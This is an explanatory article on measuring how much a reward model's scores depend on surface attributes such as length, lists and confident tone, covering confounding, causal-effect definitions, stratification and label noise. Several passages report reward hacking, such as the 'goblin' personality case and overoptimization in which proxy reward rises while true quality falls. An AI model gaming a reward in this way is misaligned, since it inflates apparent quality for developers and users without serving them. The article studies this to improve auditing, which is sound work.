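# Measuring a reward model's sensitivity to a surface attribute that correlates with quality

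## Reward models, surface attributes and the problem of correlation with quality

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward, which should reflect how good the response is. AI developers use reward models as a cheap substitute for human judgment, mainly when training chatbots. They build these models from people's choices between responses, which depend on many things, including correctness, length, list formatting and how confident the wording is. A reward model can learn to reward any of these. Measuring how much length alone raises the reward is difficult because longer responses are often better.

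### From human choices to a reward

The standard procedure, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. People see a prompt x with two responses and say which they prefer, a much easier job than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The reward model then learns to predict their choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

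P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x. If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible by maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the comparisons.

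Only differences in reward enter this formula. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in features between the winning and losing responses. Any feature that is more common in winning responses than in losing ones, including a feature of presentation, can therefore receive a weight, whatever the raters' reasons were.

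Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people rated the answers of 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, while the other was out of date. GPT-4's answer was also many times longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these differences led the rater to prefer it. That can be learned only from other comparisons, in which correctness, length and caution vary separately.

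### What developers do with the reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This needs no further training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measure how far it moves the output away from the original model using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They calculate it as log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly, from about 1.8 at N = 16 to 5.9 at N = 1,000.

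Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model under training the policy, written π, and the model as it stood beforehand the reference policy, π_ref. The policy should earn a high reward without straying too far from where it began, so the training objective is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy with no such restraint can drift towards responses that exploit its errors. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Some papers, the survey by Liu and colleagues among them, write τ for it.) The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

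π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Practical training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

Rewards and β appear in the formula only as a ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. The size of a reward model's sensitivity to length therefore matters as well as its sign.

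Optimization of either kind can lead to reward hacking, in which reward rises but quality does not. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case. The company had used a special reward to train a playful "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Staff later compared outputs to the same problems and found that the reward tended to be higher for those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, although these words did not make answers more useful. Mentions of these creatures became more common over successive models and spread to conversations where the user had not selected the personality.

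Gao and colleagues had produced the general pattern under controlled conditions four years earlier. They used one large "gold" reward model to stand in for human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized against those models. As optimization continued, the trained models' reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

### Surface attributes and why they go with quality

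A surface attribute is a feature of a response's presentation, such as length, lists, emojis or tone, that can change while the substance stays the same. Quality is how well the response serves the user, including whether it is correct, regardless of how any reward model scores it. Some attributes are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by the number of characters and bold text by the number of double asterisks, which mark it in the raw output. Confidence is harder to measure, so researchers often ask another language model which of two responses is more confident.

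Surface and substance are easier to separate in a definition than in actual text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates several attributes with answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. Its list example changes only the format, turning one sentence that names three benefits into a numbered list of the same three. Its length example also changes the content. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least thirty minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, so a reader who preferred it might have been responding to the extra information.

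Longer answers tend to get higher ratings in human data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 PRISM ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, comparing responses to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared on the screen. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Raters also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. In later turns of the conversations, where both responses came from the same model, the association with length was much smaller but still clearly positive, at 1.84 points.

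Part of this association is surely deserved, because a thorough answer needs room. The clearest case is legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality and asked practicing lawyers to choose between them. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. When the researchers regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the best ones, much of the lawyers' preference for the best ones disappeared. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues don't call all of that bias, since attention to edge cases and nuance takes words. The original comparisons would be nearly useless for telling whether a reward model scores length or quality, because a model that scored only length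 would rank almost every pair the same way as one that scored only quality.

Data that developers use to train reward models shows a similar preference for lists. In 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This could be because lists can make steps and options easier to follow, or because the people or models that write better answers also tend to use lists.

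Confident wording is less clearly correlated with quality. Writers who know the answer have less need to hedge, so some correlation is plausible, but *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that language models' expressions of certainty do not consistently match how often they are right. People still relied too heavily on strongly worded answers in every language tested in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). A confidently worded answer can win a comparison because it is correct, or because the rater could not check it and took the tone as evidence.

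All these attributes correlate with votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. For *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 conversations from the site and had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait. They then measured how well these marks agreed with the human votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no useful agreement. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. Formatting and verbosity scored higher than correctness, but a language model's judgment of correctness is imperfect, and Findeis and colleagues stress that correlations cannot show what caused the votes.

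The association between length and quality also varies. In the dataset used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen and rejected responses had almost the same average length (956 and 940 characters). *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators preferred longer responses only up to the point where they became repetitive. A measurement that relies on this association will therefore change with the dataset, even if the reward model stays the same.

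### A worked example

Suppose half of all responses are good (Q = 1) and half are bad (Q = 0). Long responses (W = 1) make up 80% of the good responses but only 20% of the bad ones. Suppose also that the reward model follows the known rule reward = 2Q + 0.5W, so being good adds 2 to the reward and being long adds 0.5.

| Response | Share of all responses | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good and long | 40% | 2.5 |
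| Good and short | 10% | 2.0 |
| Bad and long | 10% | 0.5 |
| Bad and short | 40% | 0.0 |

The true effect of length can be read straight off the rule. Make any response longer while leaving its quality alone, and its reward goes up by 0.5. This is the causal effect: the change in reward when the attribute changes and everything else about the response stays fixed. (Here it is the same for every response; with a real reward model it can vary, and then it matters which responses one averages over.)

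An auditor who cannot see the rule might compare long responses with short ones. Among the long responses, 80% are good, so their average reward is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1. Among the short ones, 20% are good, so their average is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4. The difference is 1.7, more than three times the true effect of length.

The extra 1.2 comes from quality. The share of good responses is 60 percentage points higher in the long group than in the short group, and being good is worth 2, so quality alone contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In general:

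plain difference = effect of length + value of quality × (share of good among long − share of good among short)

Statisticians call this confounding. Another variable, here quality, correlates with the attribute and also affects the reward, so the plain comparison combines their effects. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with sentiment. If the negative texts in a dataset happen to contain more typos, comparing average rewards for positive and negative texts partly measures the effect of typos.

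Besides exaggerating the effect of length, the plain comparison can show an effect that doesn't exist or get its sign wrong. If the 0.5 were removed from the rule, the reward model would ignore length completely, but the comparison would still give 1.2. If the reward model instead subtracted 0.5 for length, the comparison would give 0.7, although the true effect is negative. Collecting more responses of the same kind doesn't correct the error, because it only makes the estimate of 1.7 more precise.

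The mistake also affects predicted choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a true effect of 0.5 means this reward model favors a long response over an equally good short one with probability 62%. An auditor who mistook 1.7 for the effect would expect 85%.

Researchers try to recover the 0.5 in four ways. They can stratify, sorting existing responses by some measure of quality and comparing long with short only within each group. They can use matched pairs, finding or building two responses to the same prompt that are equal in quality but differ in length. They can use counterfactual rewrites, instructing a language model to change only the length of a response. Or they can use controlled perturbations, applying a fixed edit, usually by rule, such as adding filler of a set length, and recording how the reward changes.

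## What exactly is being estimated

Papers on reward models use "length bias" for several measurements. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the correlation between length and reward over a set of responses, which was 0.533 for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ranks 50 responses to each prompt by reward and measures the average length at each rank. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies models that judge answers about images, subtracts a judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better.

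None of these numbers measures the causal effect of length. Quality can produce the correlations, as in the worked example, and an accuracy gap can arise because the pairs with a longer winner are easier.

### The association and three average effects

Reber and colleagues define the alternatives in the language of clinical trials, with the attribute in the role of the treatment. Let W = 1 for a long response and W = 0 for a short one. Each response Y to a prompt X has a long version, Y(1), and a short version, Y(0), which are identical apart from length. The dataset contains only one of the two. Writing R for the reward and E for an average over the dataset:

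association = E[R(X, Y) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y) | W = 0]

average treatment effect (ATE) = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The ATT is the reward that the long responses would lose if someone shortened them. The ATU is the reward that the short responses would gain if someone lengthened them. The ATE covers both groups, weighted by their shares of the data:

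ATE = P(W = 1) · ATT + P(W = 0) · ATU

The association equals the ATT plus a term for confounding:

association = ATT + (E[R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1] − E[R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0])

The part in brackets is the lead that the long responses would keep over the short ones even after someone had shortened them.

In the worked example, every response gained 0.5 from being long, so the ATE, ATT and ATU were all 0.5. Suppose instead that being long adds 1 to the reward of a good response and nothing to the reward of a bad one. Good responses make up 80% of the long group and 20% of the short group, so the ATT is 0.8 and the ATU is 0.2. The two groups are the same size, so the ATE is 0.5. The association is 2.0, of which 1.2 is confounding.

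The effects differ when the value of length depends on something that is more common in one group than in the other. That could be quality or starting length, since 100 more words may do more for a one-line answer than for an essay. Reber and colleagues found large gaps between the effects in real reward models and compare this to the asymmetries in human preferences. The comparison is loose because the usual kind of reward model scores each response on its own, so the difference between the long and short versions is the same whichever version was the original. If the two versions differ only in length, a gap between ATT and ATU can only come from differences between the responses in the two groups.

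The effect to estimate depends on the decision it will inform. A developer who worries that a policy with short answers will learn to write long ones needs the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), estimated on that policy's answers. A developer considering shortening long answers needs the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT).

The association is itself useful for describing how the reward model treats long responses as they usually occur. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the effect of an attribute together with everything that normally accompanies it the "natural" effect. Humor in film scripts, for instance, tends to come with optimism. To isolate the effect of humor, a researcher has to choose a distribution for the rest of the text and use the same one with and without humor. Taking that distribution from all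 the texts gives a counterpart of the ATE, and taking it from only the humorous ones gives a counterpart of the ATT.

In *Text-Transport*, Lin and Morency (2023) studied hate speech on social media and found that the effects of attributes shifted significantly between bodies of text. An estimate of sensitivity is therefore specific to its audit distribution, the set of prompts and responses on which it was measured. Lamparth and colleagues likewise note that regression coefficients depend on the reward model, the audit distribution and the other features in the regression.

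### "Longer" is not one treatment

The formulas above assume that each response has a single long version, but a writer can lengthen a response by repeating it, padding it with empty phrases, or adding facts and reasons.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried several of these changes on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a language model compares two systems' answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a change that made no difference would have a win rate of 50%. The win rate was below 50% for answers pasted three times and for answers full of broad, unrelated details. It was above 50% when the prompt asked for comprehensive coverage, and reached 70.16% when the prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic. Lengthening an answer could therefore raise or lower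 its win rate, depending on what was added. The judge was GPT-4 and not a reward model, so these figures may not carry over to reward models, but "the effect of length" is ambiguous for them too.

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses a claim by Hernán and Taubman that "the effect of obesity" on mortality is poorly defined, because exercise and liposuction can both reduce weight but may affect survival differently. It objects that such a strict rule would prevent anyone from studying states such as obesity or high cholesterol as causes. That objection has less force for reward models, because an auditor can write padded, repetitive and more detailed versions of the same response and score all three, while epidemiologists cannot assign people a body weight.

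When a language model lengthens a response, the instruction defines the treatment. Reber and colleagues note that "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" are different requests and produce different edits. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response longer and change nothing else, which left open how to lengthen it.

Strictly, nobody can follow that instruction, because adding words without adding facts lowers the number of facts per word. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar limit: a very short response has room for only a few exclamation marks, so an auditor cannot vary their number freely while holding length fixed.

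### Total and direct effects

Much of what length does to a reward may happen through the information that extra words carry. The total effect of length is the change in reward when a response gets longer and its content grows as it normally would. The direct effect is the change when the response gets longer but its content stays fixed:

total effect = E[R(long, usual content of a long response) − R(short, usual content of a short response)]

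direct effect = E[R(long, same content) − R(short, same content)]

Suppose 100 extra words usually bring two relevant facts, each fact adds 0.4 to the reward, and the words themselves subtract 0.2. The total effect is then +0.6 and the direct effect is −0.2. Two auditors could correctly report opposite signs for this reward model if one estimated the total effect and the other the direct effect.

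Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects judgments mainly through the amount of information in a response. They measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. This is a crude measure, because unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to a direct effect by comparing a verbose and a concise correct answer to the same question. Every reward model tested had a statistically significant length effect, but the direction and size varied widely. One model, based on the older language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones at their original lengths. When the correct answers were made verbose, it favored them at a high rate, an improvement that is hard to attribute to better detection of correctness.

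The word "direct" can mislead because its meaning depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use it for the effect of a system's quality on the judge when length is equal, and they treat the effect through length as an indirect one they want to remove. For Lamparth and colleagues, length has a direct effect on true quality, through comprehensiveness, and indirect effects through hedging and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A claim about a direct effect is therefore incomplete unless it states what the researcher held fixed.

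### Should a reward model pay for length at all?

There is a reasonable case that a reward model should respond to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing length bias, but leaves open whether the correct correlation between length and preference is zero. People tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and some users ask for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues warn that a correction can remove the informative part of an attribute along with the rest, and that subtracting a smaller amount generally does not solve this. A reward model that cannot detect whether an answer is complete will also predict people's choices better if it uses length as a proxy for completeness.

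The reward should go to the information, not the words. Length is a useful sign of completeness only until someone starts adding words for their own sake. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected because people in their data showed similar biases, but the public leaderboard then gave developers a reason to exploit the judge. One GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. After a statistical adjustment for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjusted rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The swing in win rates is weaker evidence of empty verbosity than it looks, because the prompt for longer answers asked for "as much detail as possible", and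 some of that detail may have been useful.

Rewarding informativeness also has a problem, because information can be wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, judges tended to favor the more informative answer even when it was incorrect. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but dropped to slightly above random guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

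Except when a prompt asks for a particular length, a sensible target for the direct effect of length is close to zero, or slightly negative because padding wastes the reader's time. The total effect has no such obvious target because someone has to decide what the added content is worth, and researchers usually ask people to judge this.

### People as the yardstick

Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute they took 100 queries and used double rewrites by GPT-4o to produce two responses, y′ with more of the attribute and y with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection. Let Δᵢ be the reward of y′ minus the reward of y in pair i, and let Hᵢ be 1 if the majority chose y′ and 0 otherwise.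 For N pairs:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |1[Δᵢ > 0] − Hᵢ|

The expression 1[Δᵢ > 0] equals 1 when the reward model scores y′ higher and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute, and the miscalibration rate is the share in which its ranking differs from the human majority's. A reward model and a human panel can have equal skews and still disagree on every pair, for example if the model scores the longer version higher in one half of the pairs and the panel prefers it in the other half.

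The reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favored it in 33.7%. Across all five attributes, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each attribute with the choices. The correlation averaged +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

Their figures for jargon show how much an association can differ from an effect, even in human judgments. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. In the constructed pairs, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. The two figures come from different people and prompts, but they fit the idea that jargon in ordinary data often accompanies expertise.

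The 39.4% should be compared with how often people disagree with each other. For length, 89 pairs remained after ties and three-way splits were removed, and the published agreement rate implies that the judges were unanimous on only 14 of them. Three judges choosing at random between the two versions would be unanimous on about 22. The overall preference for shorter versions is still hard to attribute to chance, but the majority verdict on any single length pair is very noisy. Averaged over the five attributes, an individual judge differed from the panel's majority about 22% of the time. This underestimates human disagreement because each judge's own vote counted towards the majority.

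Because of this noise, skew is a more dependable measure than miscalibration for length. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples that penalized the longer version, length skew fell by 15.2 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. The vagueness results need a different caution, because the three judges were the researchers themselves.

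Agreement with people also doesn't show that the people are right. The reward models came closest to the human majority on list structure, with a miscalibration rate of about 15%. They favored the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and the human judges favored it about as often. Perhaps the structure made the answers easier to use, or perhaps people and reward models both respond to an orderly appearance. The miscalibration rate would be the same in either case. *Beyond Reward Hacking* raises the second possibility for length, suggesting that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better ones. A reward model that had learned this habit from annotators would do well when compared with similar people.

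A different panel may not share the bias, but it may have others. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis in which a rule of preferring neutral answers to informative ones matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in PRISM and only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. To learn whether an attribute deserves its reward, an auditor needs evidence that does not rest on raters' impressions, such as an answer key or a test of what readers learned.

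### Units

Suppose an auditor reports that length adds 0.05 to the reward. Whether that is a lot depends on the reward model. In examples from Reber and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX scored a film review full of typos at −7.6 and a corrected version at −5.6, while another, ArmoRM, scored their sample responses between roughly 0.04 and 0.17. An effect of 0.05 would be barely noticeable on FsfairX's scale but more than a third of ArmoRM's range in these examples. The Bradley-Terry formula gives reward differences a common meaning, the log-odds that one response is preferred to another, but developers do not train every reward model with it, and models trained with it can still have different scales.

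The arbitrary zero point doesn't affect comparisons within a single prompt, but it can distort an average over many prompts. If responses to prompts that call for long answers all get high rewards, length will appear to raise the reward even if it never affects which response to a given prompt scores higher. Lamparth and colleagues remove this distortion by subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the attribute before estimating the relationship between them.

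Reber and colleagues account for scale by reporting Cohen's d, the difference in average reward divided by a standard deviation of rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves d unchanged. However, the standard deviation depends on the dataset. A difference of 0.5 in average reward gives a d of about 0.4 if the standard deviation is 1.2, but 1.25 in a set of similar answers with a standard deviation of 0.4. Two values of d are therefore comparable only if they come from the same responses.

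The change in win probability is easier to interpret. For two otherwise equal responses, it is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(Δ) minus 50%. The result depends on whether the reward differences are averaged before or after they are converted to probabilities. Suppose lengthening adds 3 to the reward in half of the pairs and subtracts 1 in the other half. The average effect is +1, which converts to a win probability of 73%. Converting each pair first and then averaging gives 61%. Skew, which ignores the size of each difference, is 50%. Skew can also overstate the effect. If lengthening added only 0.01 to every reward, skew would be 100% even though the predicted win probability would be barely above 50%.

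Doubling every reward leaves skew and Cohen's d unchanged, but it moves predicted win probabilities further from 50% and, at the same β, changes the optimized policy. It is therefore safer to compare reward models by skew or Cohen's d, computed on the same set of responses. Predicting what a policy will do also requires the raw effect and β.

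## Stratifying and regressing on existing responses

The easiest way to estimate a reward model's sensitivity to length is to use existing responses, because nobody has to write or edit any text. An auditor scores the responses, measures their length, and tries to remove the influence of quality statistically, much as an epidemiologist compares smokers with nonsmokers of the same age. The responses are also ones that people or language models actually produced. But the auditor needs a good measure of quality, and both long and short responses at every quality level.

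### Comparing responses of equal quality

Stratification has five steps:

1. Score every response with the reward model.
2. Measure the attribute, for example by counting words and choosing a cutoff between short and long.
3. Give each response a quality label, which could come from an answer key, software tests, human ratings or another language model.
4. Within each group of responses that share a label, subtract the average reward of the short responses from the average reward of the long ones.
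5. Average these differences over the groups.

In symbols, with s standing for a group and w for its weight:

estimate = Σ w(s) · (average reward of long responses in s − average reward of short responses in s)

The weights determine which effect is estimated. Weighting each group by its share of all responses gives the ATE, weighting by its share of the long responses gives the ATT, and weighting by its share of the short responses gives the ATU.

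In the worked example, the reward was 2Q + 0.5W and the plain comparison gave 1.7. An auditor who knows the true quality of each response can make the comparison separately among good and bad responses. The difference is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 among good responses and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 among bad ones. Each group holds half of the data, so the estimate is the average of the two differences, 0.5, which is correct.

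Regression does the same job in one step. The auditor fits

reward = a + τ · W + γ · Q + error

and reads off τ, the difference in reward between long and short responses of equal quality. In the example, least squares returns τ = 0.5 and γ = 2. Regression is more convenient when length and quality are continuous numbers or when there are several confounders, but the auditor has to assume a shape for the relationship. The equation above assumes that length is worth the same at every level of quality. If it isn't, τ is still an average over the groups, but an odd one, because least squares gives most weight to groups in which long and short responses are evenly mixed. A group of 1,000 responses that are half long counts about 13 times as much as a group of 1,000 that are 98% long. Adding a term for W × Q, and then averaging over the responses of interest, avoids this.

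Looking at groups separately before averaging them can reveal opposite effects that would cancel out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes about race and religion but text that fit stereotypes about gender and professions. These tendencies cancelled, so the overall score was near zero. Similarly, when Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, sorted responses by tone, very negative ones beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. An average effect of negativity would mix those prompts with ordinary ones.

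### Noisy quality labels

The estimate is right only if the auditor has measured every confounder. Within a group, long and short responses should not differ, on average, in anything besides length that affects the reward. Quality is the hardest confounder to measure, and a moderately good quality label removes surprisingly little of the confounding.

Suppose the label in the worked example is right 80% of the time, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with length. The responses then divide as follows:

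| Response | Labeled good | Labeled bad | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good and long | 32% | 8% | 2.5 |
| Good and short | 8% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Bad and long | 2% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Bad and short | 8% | 32% | 0.0 |

Among the responses labeled good, the long ones average a reward of (32 × 2.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 34 = 2.38 and the short ones average (8 × 2.0 + 8 × 0) / 16 = 1.00, a difference of 1.38. Among those labeled bad, the long ones average (8 × 2.5 + 8 × 0.5) / 16 = 1.50 and the short ones average (2 × 2.0 + 32 × 0) / 34 = 0.12, which is also a difference of 1.38. The estimate is therefore 1.38, and a regression of reward on length and the label gives the same number.

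The plain comparison overstated the effect by 1.20. Stratifying by this label still overstates it by 0.88, so almost three quarters of the error remains. Most short responses are bad, so even a modest labeling error rate puts many of them in the group labeled good. In that group, 94% of the long responses are actually good but only half of the short ones are, so the auditor is comparing long and short responses as if they were equally good when the long ones are better on average.

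The estimate improves slowly as the labels become more accurate. It is 1.06 when the label is right 90% of the time, 0.82 at 95%, and 0.57 at 99%, which is still 15% too high. An auditor can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of labels against careful judgments and then correct for it, but the simple correction works only if the label is equally reliable for long and short responses.

### Labels that share the bias

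In the worked example, 80% of responses are either good and long or bad and short. A judge who ignored the content and called every long response good would also be right 80% of the time. Stratifying by this judge's labels gives no estimate, because the group labeled good contains only long responses and the group labeled bad contains only short ones. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can therefore fail in different ways, so an auditor needs to know whether the errors correlate with length as well as how many there are.

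A milder version of this problem is harder to notice. Suppose a judge gives each response a score J that equals its quality plus a bonus b for being long, so J = Q + bW. Replacing Q with J − bW in the reward rule gives

reward = 2Q + 0.5W = 2J + (0.5 − 2b) · W

A regression that controls for J therefore estimates the effect of length as 0.5 − 2b. If b is 0.25, the estimate is zero and the reward model looks unbiased. If b is 0.5, the estimate is −0.5 and the reward model appears to penalize length. The estimate measures how much more the reward model favors length than the judge does.

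In the extreme case, the quality label is the reward model's own score. Responses with the same label then have equal rewards by construction, whatever the true effect of length.

Available quality labels may well share the biases of reward models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) reports that language-model judges put style above factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short. Human preference labels are convenient because reward-model datasets already include them, but *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that the chosen response is the longer one in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Some of this preference for longer responses reflects quality, but some is probably bias. A reward model trained on these choices learns both, so an auditor who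 uses the same choices to define quality will partly hide the model's bias.

When longer responses tend to be better, random mistakes in the quality label raise the estimated effect of length because they leave some of the effect of quality in it, while a judge's bias toward longer responses lowers the estimate. The two errors can cancel, so a reasonable-looking estimate is not evidence that the label was good. Answer keys and software tests are the safest labels because style doesn't affect them, but they measure only correctness, so differences in clarity or completeness remain as confounders.

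### Groups with only one kind of response

Stratification also needs overlap, meaning that every group contains both long and short responses. Without it there is nothing to subtract.

Text data often lack overlap. A language model that likes lists may use them in nearly every answer to a certain kind of question, and in the legal documents that Yang and colleagues studied, the better document was almost always the longer one. Controlling for more confounders makes the problem worse by splitting the data into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 possible groups, so 10,000 responses would leave fewer than ten in the average group, and many groups would contain only responses with the attribute or only responses without it.

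Text also poses a problem of its own because a response's length and quality are both properties of the same words, whereas in a medical study a patient's age and the drug the patient receives are separate facts. If an auditor controlled for everything in the text, length could not vary, because two responses with exactly the same words have the same length. Even controlling for a sensible covariate, such as the number of facts, can leave little variation in length. The auditor has to control for enough of the text to remove confounding while still leaving length free to vary.

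In an early and influential analysis, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the reward that a policy gains in reinforcement learning comes from writing longer answers. They sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They calculated the change in average reward within each bin, then averaged these changes, weighting each bin by its number of responses. An auditor measuring length bias would instead stratify by quality and compare the rewards given to responses of different lengths.

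On WebGPT, a set of questions with human preference labels, the average reward rose by 0.82, but the gain within bins was only 0.02, or about 2% of the total. Gains within bins made up 27% of the total for a set of dialogues and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange. However, average length on WebGPT had grown from 100 to 230 tokens, and few bins there or on Stack Exchange contained many responses from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a policy that a stronger penalty (a larger β) had kept closer to the reference policy. The gain within bins was then 15% of the total for WebGPT, 19% for the dialogues and 57% for Stack Exchange. Most of the gain on two of the three datasets still went with a shift to longer answers, but the original 2% figure is less reliable. The analysis also doesn't show how much of the gain was due to length itself, because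 the longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

When a group has no overlap, an auditor who stratifies can drop it, and the estimate then applies only to the remaining groups. A regression often still returns an estimate, because it extrapolates from its assumed functional form. If the dataset had no long bad responses, the regression would still return 0.5, but from the good responses alone, and the auditor would be assuming that length has the same effect on the scores of bad responses. If short good responses were missing too, the data would show only that long good responses score 2.5 more than short bad ones, and any division of the 2.5 between quality and length would fit equally well.

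### Pooled and within-prompt associations

The prompt is a confounder too, and ignoring it can even reverse the sign of an association. Suppose an auditor has two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple factual question | 50 | 3.0 |
| Simple factual question | 100 | 3.5 |
| Request for an essay | 500 | −1.0 |
| Request for an essay | 550 | −0.5 |

For both prompts, the answer that is 50 words longer has a reward 0.5 higher. But across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is −0.97. This pooled correlation mostly compares essays with short factual answers, even though rewards can be meaningfully compared only between answers to the same prompt.

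Subtracting each prompt's averages, as Lamparth and colleagues do, or giving each prompt its own constant in a regression removes this distortion. The within-prompt association that remains is also the relevant one for predicting what a policy will learn, because a policy chooses among answers to the prompt it is given.

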